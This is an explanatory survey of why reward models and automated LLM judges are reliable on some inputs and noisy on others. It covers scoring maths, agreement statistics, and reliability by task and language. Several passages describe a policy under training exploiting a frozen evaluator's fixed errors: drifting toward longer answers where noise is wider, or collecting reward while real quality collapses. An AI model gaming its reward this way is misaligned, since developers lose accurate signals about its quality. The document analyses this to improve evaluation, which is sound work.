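# Uneven Reliability of Reward Models and Automated Judges

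## What does it mean for an evaluator to be noisy on some inputs and not on others?

Reward models and automated judges are AI systems that grade the outputs of other AI systems. Developers use them because people are too slow and expensive to read all the responses a language model produces in training and testing. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, and developers usually train it on human comparisons of responses. An automated judge is a general language model instructed to grade a response or choose between two. Either kind of evaluator can give grades that stay close to the true quality on some inputs and vary widely around it on others, without being too high or too low on average for any input. Statisticians call this uneven noise heteroskedasticity.

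### From human comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for two responses, and s(x, y) for the score. The formula turns a gap in score into the probability that a person prefers y₁:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₂)]))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then minimises a loss, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets out in its standard form:

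Loss = average over all comparisons of −log P(preferred response beats the other)

The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the reward model gave the response the human chose an 88% chance of being preferred, and 2.13 if it gave that response a 12% chance. The absolute level of a score is arbitrary because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the loss.

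Judges are used without this training. A judge either picks the better of two responses (pairwise) or scores each response, for example from 1 to 10 (pointwise).

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N. The developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the top scorer:

chosen response = the yᵢ among y₁, …, y_N with the largest s(x, yᵢ)

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model that writes the responses, called the policy, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Training starts from a reference policy π₀ and usually charges the new policy π for moving away from it:

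maximise: average of s(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies match, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ rarely produced. The number β sets how strongly the divergence is penalised. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2026), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, express the same idea as a cap on the divergence. One reason they give for staying close to π₀ is that the gap between score and real quality grows with distance from it.

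### Bias and spread

Call the evaluator's output the proxy score, and the quality it is meant to measure the true reward, r(x, y). The proxy score is then the true reward plus an error:

s(x, y) = r(x, y) + e(x, y)

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies evaluator errors as harmful, benign or beneficial according to their effect on training. An error's category depends on the policy as well as the evaluator.

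A region is a set of prompt-response pairs with something in common, such as a language, a task type or a style of answer. The bias in a region is the average of e, and the noise is the spread of e around that average, measured by the standard deviation σ. The average squared error equals bias² + σ², so either one alone can make an evaluator inaccurate.

Suppose one prompt has eight answers, four short and four long, and the short and long answers are equally good. The scores below are invented.

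| True reward | Proxy score, short answers | Error | Proxy score, long answers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 7 | +3 |
| 5 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 2 | −3 |
| 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 10 | +3 |
| 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 | 5 | −3 |
| Average 6 | 6 | 0 (bias) | 6 | 0 (bias) |
| | | 0.5 (spread) | | 3 (spread) |

The average score is correct in both columns, so an audit for favouritism toward long answers would find none. Yet the scores put all six pairs of short answers in the right order but only three of the six pairs of long ones, which is no better than chance. The highest of the eight scores also goes to a long answer worth 7, although a short one worth 8 was available. This problem is not limited to the example. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed errors, picking the top score from more and more candidates leads to wherever the spread is widest.

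Correcting a judge's average bias doesn't reduce the spread of its errors. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges mark 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The typical error against the human marks was 191 points. Subtracting each judge's average offset, estimated from 100 essays with human marks, reduced it to 160. Some of the remaining error comes from the human marks, which are also imperfect, but the judges' harshness or leniency clearly explains only a modest part of the total.

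### Three things called noise

Researchers use the word noise for three different phenomena, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Repeat-call noise arises because language models normally sample their output at random, so the same judge can answer the same question differently on a second call. This noise is also uneven across questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models to compare the same pair of answers 50 times on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for their question. One judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions and the other did so on ten, but for each judge the share of minority verdicts exceeded 20% on eight questions, and it reached 56% on one question. The setup inflates the noise because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between calls,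 so some of the flips reflect a preference for an answer's position.

Averaging k independent calls cuts the variance from this kind of noise to 1/k, but it does not remove errors that every call shares. In *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), judges labeled summaries three times each as factually consistent with their source or not. A majority vote raised the best judge's accuracy only from 79.4% to 80.6%. In Sunkavalli's essay scores, repeated calls accounted for 7.8% of the variance, differences in judges' overall harshness for 16.7%, and judges' disagreements over particular essays for 14.3%. Averaging three calls would cut the 7.8% to about 2.6% but would not change the other two figures.

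Switching off the randomness doesn't help either. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the sampling temperature of a Qwen judge from 1 to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely output each time. Their measure of disagreement between calls with the same instructions fell from 0.354 to 0.006, but their measure of how much the verdict depends on how those instructions are worded rose nearly fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054.

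Retraining noise is the variation between reward models that differ only in the random elements of their training. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and scored the same responses with each, on a scale from 1 to 20. The median variance of the score for the better response ran from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about two points. Much of this variation is harmless because it moves the scores of both responses together. On reasoning prompts, the score had a mean variance of 4.71, but the gap between the better and the worse response had a mean variance of only 0.09. On chat prompts, the gap still had a variance of 2.37, so the choice of training run could change which response wins.

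Averaging several retrained models reduces the error peculiar to each run, but it cannot remove the error they all inherit from the same data. Panels of different judges have a similar limit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21 carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for K judges with equal pairwise correlation ρ, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ), gives the same answer. Among the most accurate judges the correlation was 0.56, and by the same formula a panel with that correlation is never worth more than 1.8 independent judges, regardless of its size.

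The third phenomenon is the scatter of one frozen model's errors over many inputs. Developers commonly fix a reward model's weights before they train a policy against it. A given response to a given prompt then always gets the same score, so its error e(x, y) is fixed rather than random. The errors may look like noise when plotted for a thousand sampled inputs, but the model overrates the same responses every time. A policy in training can learn to produce those responses and collect the same undeserved reward each time.

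Gathering more samples from the policy does not even out the evaluator's errors across inputs. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves, for a basic form of reinforcement learning, that if the reward contains a fixed error function, the average training signal equals the correct signal plus a term that comes from the error. More samples make the estimate steadier but do not change that term.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, make the same distinction for verifiers, which are programs or models that mark an answer right or wrong. They call an error random if, given the true reward, it is independent of the question and the answer, and systematic if it is a function of both. In their arithmetic experiments, random errors mostly delayed learning. Some systematic errors, where the verifier accepted wrong answers that fit a learnable pattern, halted progress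 or destroyed the policy's ability, and the overall error rate did not predict which outcome would occur. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly found across 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

Uneven noise in a frozen model thus means that the landscape is rough in some regions and smooth in others, and it matters a lot whether the policy can move between them. If the errors are larger on Swahili prompts than on English ones, choices among Swahili answers will be worse, but the policy can't move between the two regions because users choose the language they write in. If the errors are larger on long answers than on short ones, the policy can move into the rougher region by writing longer answers.

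### Calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

Many evaluators report a probability, such as an 80% chance that a response is correct. Such an evaluator is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives 80%, the response is correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value:

P(correct | reported probability = p) = p

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of miscalibration, sorts cases into bins by reported probability and averages the gap between the mean report and the observed frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. Because each bin pools all types of input, errors in opposite directions can cancel. If an evaluator reports 80% on equal numbers of English and Swahili answers, and is right on 90% of the English and 70% of the Swahili, its calibration error is zero overall but ten points in each language. Multicalibration addresses this problem by requiring calibration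 within each of many chosen groups.

A reward that is calibrated once and then frozen can stay calibrated through training, at least on a small scale. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calibrated a judge-based reward on answers from four language models, froze it, and used it to train a fifth. Across 25,600 answers from the changing policy, checked against an answer key, the average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. This test involved a small policy and questions with definite answers.

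Uncertainty about a score comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty reflects a shortage of training data, and more data would remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data there is, because people themselves disagree about which response is better. *RewardUQ* gives the standard way to split the variance of a preference label into the two:

total variance = variance of the predicted probability across plausible models + average variance of the label within each model

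If ten plausible reward models all put the chance of a person preferring y₁ at 50%, the total variance is 0.25, all of it aleatoric, because every model predicts that people are split. If five of them instead predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it is now epistemic and 0.09 aleatoric. Each model now predicts that most people will agree, but the models differ on which response people will prefer. More comparisons would show which prediction is right in the second case, but would not reduce the variance in the first.

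Ensembles of reward models use retraining noise as a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This uncertainty is different from error, because ten models that learned the same mistake from the same data will agree with one another and appear to be right.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Benchmarks for reward models mostly report accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. Over several regions, this figure is a weighted average:

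overall accuracy = Σ (share of pairs in region) × (accuracy in region)

Suppose 90% of a benchmark's pairs involve short answers, which the evaluator ranks with 95% accuracy, and 10% involve long ones, which it ranks with 60% accuracy. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. An evaluator with 91.5% accuracy on both kinds would have the same overall accuracy, so that figure alone can't distinguish the two evaluators.

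In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists and got 85 of its 1,800 verdicts (4.72%) wrong. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of those errors. Each item applied to at most 14 answers, so the judge was wrong more than a third of the time on those five items and about 3.5% of the time on the others.

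The average also depends on the benchmark's mix of inputs, and training can produce a different mix. If the policy in the invented example shifts toward long answers until they make up 60% of the pairs, accuracy drops to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. For this reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular set of prompts and distribution of responses, and warns that accuracy measured on other models' outputs may be misleading.

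The tests in *R-Align* (2026) support the warning. Two evaluators, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, did about equally well on standard benchmarks. When each was used as the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the quality of the policy trained on RRM-32B's scores collapsed across general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The comparison does not establish that uneven noise was the cause, since two evaluators with equal accuracy can differ in many ways. Consistent with this result, *RewardBench 2* (2025), an accuracy benchmark, concludes that its own scores are a good guide for best-of-N, but that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning.

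## How much does reliability differ between kinds of task?

Evaluators are far more reliable on some tasks than on others. Current judges match people closely when checking whether an AI agent carried out a specific step, but they disagree with one another about whether financial advice is safe. The size of these differences depends on how agreement is measured. The most common measure, the share of cases in which two raters give the same verdict, can be very high even for a judge that never detects a problem.

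### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a person and a judge each label the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. The counts are invented.

| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: safe | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Person: unsafe | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They agree on 90 responses, mostly because safe responses are so common. The judge caught only two of the seven responses that the person considered unsafe. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that two raters would reach if they kept their overall rates but handed out labels at random:

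κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e = 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.87, so κ = 0.03 / 0.13 = 0.23. If half the responses had been unsafe and the ten errors had again split evenly, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of how language models set up risk predictions, reports that its judge agreed with the human labels on 102 of 105 responses about whether a description was faithful. The judge had passed every response, including the three inaccurate ones. Because it always gave the same label, its kappa was zero.

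Cohen's kappa handles two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends it to a panel by taking, for each item, the share of rater pairs that agree, and by computing chance agreement from the whole panel's label frequencies. If five of six judges say safe and one says unsafe, 10 of the 15 pairs agree. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

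When every rater gives every item a yes-or-no label, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Unlike kappa, alpha also works with missing ratings and numerical labels. With numerical labels, it can count a 2 against an 8 as a worse disagreement than a 7 against an 8.

These statistics also have weaknesses. Kappa depends on how common each label is, so it can differ between two tasks on which a judge is equally accurate. A judge that is right on 95% of safe responses and 95% of unsafe ones has a kappa of 0.90 if half of the responses are unsafe, but only 0.63 if 5% are. Kappa also doesn't show the direction of errors. In the table above, the judge was too strict five times and too lenient five times, which is noise without bias. Ten errors in the same direction would be mainly bias, but kappa would hardly change. Finally, judges that make the same mistake agree with one another, as reward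 models do, so checking their accuracy requires someone who knows the right answers.

### Preferred answers and correct answers

In *Reliability without Validity*, the largest comparison across benchmarks, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three sets of response pairs. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of open-ended chat answers, labeled with expert preferences. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, in areas such as mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. For 17 of the judges, they measured the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which a judge's verdict changes when the two responses swap places.

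| Benchmark | Raw agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge | Average flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 9.9% |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 17.3% |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | not measured |

On MT-Bench, kappa is 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only part of it. With three possible labels (first, second or tie) and chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie and kappa appears to include them. If so, kappa on chat is low partly because judges picked a winner in pairs that people called a tie.

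The narrow range of scores on MT-Bench also suggests that the human labels limit how well judges can score, since people often disagree about chat preferences. Judges that score nearly the same there differ enormously on JudgeBench, so a good rank on one benchmark is weak evidence of a good rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

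Flip rates show unreliability without human labels. If one response is better, a judge that reverses its verdict when the responses are swapped must be wrong in one of the two orders. Between the easier benchmark and the harder one, the flip rate rises from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o-mini, both weaker judges, but falls from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which tasks are harder therefore depends partly on the judge.

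Qwen 3 8B, a small judge, gave almost the same verdicts on every repeated run of MT-Bench (an alpha of 0.992 across runs), yet it picked the response in one particular position about 69% of the time. Once a developer shuffles the order of the responses, this position bias no longer favours either response on average, but it adds noise to the comparison of their quality.

The 21 judges date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, and Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the reasoning that several of them normally do before answering. Judges allowed to reason at length could show smaller differences between tasks.

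### Ten reward models and four categories

Banerjee and colleagues broke down the retraining noise among their ten reward models by RewardBench's four categories, including Chat-Hard, which consists of chat pairs chosen to be difficult. The first two columns of numbers give the variance of the better response's score, and the next two give the variance of the gap between its score and the worse response's.

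| Category | Score variance: mean | Median | Gap variance: mean | Median | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 3.81 | 2.37 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 4.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 5.14 | 1.56 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 4.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Scores vary most on safety, but gaps vary most on chat and least on reasoning. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows how this can happen. If the scores of the two responses each have variance V across the ten models and correlation ρ with each other, the gap between them has variance 2V(1 − ρ). The correlation is almost perfect on reasoning pairs, so nearly all the variation cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It is much lower on chat pairs, so less of the variation cancels.

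Low variance in the score gap does not show that the reward models judge reasoning best. The gap between the two responses varies less across models on Chat-Hard than on ordinary chat, although the hard pairs are by design more likely to mislead an evaluator. One likely reason is that the two responses in an easy pair differ a lot. If the ten models agree on the winner but score on different scales, a wide gap will vary more than a narrow one. Two reasoning answers that differ by one wrong step may get almost the same score from all ten models, which would give a tiny variance even though the ranking is unreliable.

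The ten models also share everything except their final layer. Banerjee and colleagues trained one network, Gemma-2B-IT, froze it, and fitted ten final layers of 2,048 weights each. Any mistake in the shared network affects all ten scores, so it does not show up as variance. The table therefore measures disagreement, and probably understates the noise that ten fully independent training runs would show. Still, it shows that disagreement varies within categories as well as between them. The mean gap variance on Chat-Hard is more than three times the median, so a minority of pairs accounts for most of the disagreement.

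### Overt harm and regulated advice

The safety category in that table covers very different questions. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds. 300 prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another 56 concerned overt harm such as violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered all the prompts, and six judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response. The table gives the agreement among the judges on the English responses.

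| Question about the response | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

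The judges agree on helpfulness equally often in the two sets, but alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.19 for the advice set and 0.78 for the other. Nearly all the advice received the same label, so the judges would often agree on it by chance. Agreement depends as much on the question the judges are asked as on the subject. They agree fairly well about whether a violent request was refused, which is clear from the text, but hardly at all about cultural sensitivity in either set.

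Judges can each be consistent and still produce an alpha near zero on the safety of advice. If five judges call every response safe and a sixth calls every response unsafe, raw agreement is 67% and Fleiss' kappa is −0.20. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved much like the sixth judge, marking most of the advice as unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from one judge's stricter standard, which would bias the results of a developer who used that judge alone.

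Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested each judge's consistency by rewriting every piece of advice in ten ways that kept its facts and overall assessment. Alpha for the safety verdict across these versions ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different verdicts to the two versions in about 22% of pairs. This looks like noise that a policy could exploit by changing its wording, though some rewrites made the endorsement stronger or more cautious, which can be a good reason to change a safety verdict.

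The study has no correct labels, so its statistics measure disagreement, not error. However, a manual reading of some of Gemini's verdicts suggests one systematic error, which is that Gemini was better at noticing what a response contained than what it left out. It sometimes passed responses as safe when they predicted a credit score in a single flat sentence with no disclaimer, even though the instructions asked about warnings.

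*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports much higher agreement on the narrower question of whether a model complied with a harmful request. Two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, had a kappa of 0.90 over 140 responses. Their agreement ranged from 85% on requests about elections to 100% on corruption and surveillance. With 20 responses per subject, that is a difference of three responses, which could easily be due to chance.

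### Fourteen subjects and the length of a solution

Exam questions have an answer key, so researchers can use them to measure accuracy as well as agreement. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, trained four types of reward model and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a ten-choice exam in 14 subjects including law, health and engineering. An outcome reward model scores a worked solution as a whole. A process reward model scores each step and combines the scores, here by taking the lowest. Either type can be discriminative, returning a number directly, or generative, writing out a check of the solution before giving a verdict.

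The table shows the percentage of correct answers after best-of-16 selection from the outputs of three of the five language models tested. Majority voting picks the most frequent answer and needs no reward model. The last row is the percentage of questions on which at least one of the 16 solutions was correct, which is the upper limit for any selection method.

| Selection method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
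|---|---|---|---|
| One random solution | 40.4 | 50.3 | 65.9 |
| Majority voting | 48.4 | 57.5 | 72.0 |
| Discriminative outcome model | 61.1 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
| Discriminative process model | 60.3 | 64.9 | 72.6 |
| Generative outcome model | 65.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Generative process model | 59.7 | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| Best possible selection | 83.8 | 85.9 | 90.2 |

The ranking of the four types depends on the subject. On mathematics, Lee and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that the discriminative process model beats the discriminative outcome model. Across all 14 subjects, those two perform equally well, and the generative outcome model does best. Reliability also depends on which model wrote the solutions. The discriminative outcome model captures 48% of the possible improvement over choosing at random when SmolLM3-3B wrote them, but only 26% when Llama-3.1-70B did, and in that case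 it hardly beats majority voting.

Lee and colleagues explain the weakness of process models by the length of solutions. Each step gives the model another opportunity for error. If it wrongly rejects 2% of good steps, independently of one another, a fully correct solution of five steps survives with a probability of 90%, but one of 30 steps with only 55%. Their theorem makes the point for a score formed by multiplying the step scores. The logarithm of that score is a sum, so the errors of the T steps add up:

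average squared log-error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here σ² is the minimum average error variance per step, k is the number of steps over which errors remain correlated, and −ρ is the lowest covariance allowed between two steps' errors. As long as σ² exceeds 2kρ, the error grows at least in proportion to the length. Under the matching theorem for outcome models, their error stays below a constant, but this follows almost directly from an assumption that the error's spread doesn't depend on length.

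In the experiments, both process models lost accuracy relative to the outcome models on longer solutions. Comparisons between subjects give weaker evidence. The generative process model's improvement over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61 over 14 subjects), but the discriminative model's improvement was almost uncorrelated with solution length (−0.06).

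Some of the length effect is bias. Process models consistently underrate solutions that contain a mistake but recover and reach the right answer, because their training treats everything after a wrong step as wrong. Such solutions made up 15.3% of the solutions in a mathematics test set, and process models did particularly badly on them. The rest of the length effect is closer to noise whose spread grows with length. The policy can control the number of steps in a solution, but not the subject of the question.

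Training data may add to the differences between subjects. To train the generative process model, Lee and colleagues kept only written checks that matched labels from another language model. This filter kept 39% of the checks in computer science but 13.5% in engineering, and it removed mostly long solutions. Improvements tended to be smaller in subjects where the filter distorted the range of solution lengths more (a correlation of −0.63). However, a looser filter raised the overall share kept from 28% to 45.5% but improved best-of-16 accuracy by only about half a point, so the filter is probably not the main cause of the differences.

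### Code

Code judges have shown a bias toward rejection. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes RTLReview-Bench (Mahmud, 2026), in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing chips. Simulation confirmed which modules were correct. The models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, but all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

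When verdicts are yes or no, a bias of this sort also adds noise. If a judge wrongly rejects a share q of correct modules, its average error on them is q and the standard deviation of its error is √(q(1 − q)). At 59%, the standard deviation is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5. For faulty modules, where the error rate is 3.5%, it is 0.18, so the judge's verdicts are much more scattered on correct code.

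Judgments of how useful code is can be fairly reliable. In *DevBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored code completions for relevance and helpfulness, and three people scored 450 of them. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and the average human scores was 0.81, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. Constant harshness doesn't affect a correlation, so the differences between languages reflect scatter, some of it in the human scores. CodeJudgeBench uses pairs of good and bad code verified in advance, as *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes. The same judge chose the correct response in 74.7% of these pairs, which is equivalent to a kappa of about 0.49, since guessing would give 50%.

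### Long agent transcripts

An AI agent's transcript can run to hundreds of steps, and *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, notes that the meaning of each step depends on the steps before it. Judges can be very consistent on such transcripts without being right. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), judges repeated their own verdicts on 98.2% of the episodes but matched the benchmark's automatic scoring on only 56.2%. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the automatic scoring. AgentRewardBench (Lù and colleagues, 2025), which had experts review 1,302 transcripts of web agents, found that rule-based scoring under-reported the agents' success.

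Other work cited in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* does show a bias. When an agent's final answer was correct, judges found only 45% of the defects in its earlier steps (Mohammadi, 2026), apparently because the correct answer made them more lenient about those steps.

Reliability differs greatly with the type of check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three people on 200 examples of coding agents at work. The judges did well on narrow checks, such as whether the agent had read certain files or damaged its environment. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires combining evidence from the entire log. Judges of single responses also have difficulty with instruction-following. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), a set of 485 comparisons passed the overall tests of judge quality, but a strict measure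 of agreement on precise instructions was only 0.377.

Detailed checklists can bring a judge's agreement with people close to the level of agreement between people. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 used a checklist for each task and matched a human on 96% of 941 decisions about an agent's work. Two runs of the judge differed from each other about as often as either differed from the human, so random variation between runs may explain much of the remaining disagreement. *iPrefBench* (2026) found similar agreement for agents that operate phones. Judges can therefore be reliable on long transcripts if someone has already broken the question into small parts.

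### Facts, law, medicine and research ideas

On factual recall, the judge in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol, disagreed with human annotators on about 8% of responses. Most of these disagreements cancelled out, so its estimate of how often a model recalled the complete answer was only 1.4 percentage points too high on average. The estimate was slightly too high for all four models tested, which suggests a small lenient bias.

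Agreement is lower in law. *LexRubric* (2026) had three legal experts and Qwen3.6-27B use the same checklists to assess answers to open-ended legal questions. The table compares its result with those for agents and facts.

| Task | Raw agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's decisions (*SkillForgeBench*) | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| Phone agent, each criterion (*iPrefBench*) | 95.7% | 0.89 |
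| Factual recall (*Blind Men and the Elephant*) | 90–93% | 0.82–0.88 |
| Legal answers (*LexRubric*) | 79.4% | 0.59 |

The legal figure combines noise, bias and any disagreement among the experts themselves. It also comes from a smaller judge than GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6-Sol, so it can't be attributed entirely to the subject. The choice of judge matters within law too. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three experts rated the sentencing factors that a model had extracted from 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than GPT-4o's did, possibly because GPT-4o had seen less Chinese legal text in training.

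Lee and colleagues tested their reward models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with known answers, and the generative models were much more accurate than the discriminative ones. Open-ended health advice has no answer key, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for an AI dental hygiene coach, warns against using a judge's repeatability as a substitute for one. It cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

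Some tasks are hard for people too. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59 on average, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The judge fell short of the experts only on soundness, where the experts also agreed least. Much of the judge's apparent error here comes from disagreement among the experts, so a better judge could not remove it.

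## How much does reliability differ between languages?

In a recent test of 22 judges, the strongest was almost as accurate at ranking answers in Kazakh as in English, while several smaller judges lost five points or more. Kazakh, like Swahili or Telugu, is a low-resource language, meaning little text exists to train models on. Absolute scores differ more between languages than rankings do. Reward models tend to give the same response a higher score in Greek or Hindi than in English. The usual accuracy tests can't detect this systematic bias.

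### The same answers in several languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five judges mark answers from five datasets, each with the same items in several languages. The datasets cover 25 languages in total. Every answer was the dataset's own correct answer, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. A judge that responds only to content should give an item the same verdict in every language, so Fu and Liu treated the languages as raters and measured their agreement beyond chance with Fleiss' kappa.

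| Task | Share of answers accepted, lowest to highest judge | Kappa across languages, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 79–98% | 0.07–0.37 |
| Mathematics | 56–85% | 0.10–0.26 |
| Translation | 54–94% | 0.08–0.17 |
| Dialogue | 75–87% | 0.21–0.38 |
| Summaries | 56–90% | 0.17–0.54 |

Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but their 25 yes-or-no results average 0.24, and their results for grades from 1 to 5 average 0.17. Agreement is lower for grades partly because Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement.

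The judges accepted most answers, so a judge's kappa can be low here even when its verdicts usually agree across languages. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the reading-comprehension answers, and its kappa of 0.14 implies that its verdicts in any two languages agreed on about 96% of them. It made its few mistakes on different answers in different languages, which looks like noise. Kappa also drops when a judge is stricter in one language than in another, so these figures reflect both noise and bias.

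Automated judges agreed with their own English verdicts more closely in European languages than in low-resource ones. On reading comprehension, Cohen's kappa between English and either German or Spanish ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, Llama 3.3's verdicts in Telugu and English had a kappa of 0.002. Model size made no consistent difference among Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised its kappa on reading comprehension from 0.25 to 0.32. A majority vote of three open models was more consistent than the best of the three on only two of the five tasks, though it usually beat the worst by a wide margin.

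Fu and Liu also conclude that multilingual training doesn't directly help, because Aya Expanse, a model built for many languages, was no more consistent than the others. That comparison is weak, since Aya differs from the other models in much more than its training languages. A later result suggests that multilingual training does help, at least with accuracy. The reward models in *mR3* (2025), trained on 72 languages, beat models up to nine times their size on multilingual benchmarks.

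### How often researchers check their judges

Datasets with known answers are scarcest in the languages where judges are weakest. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews how researchers deal with this shortage. It found 650 papers that mention automated judges in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology. Of these, 33 used a judge as an evaluator in multilingual or low-resource work. Twenty-three of the 33 compared the judge with people or with known labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check the judge.

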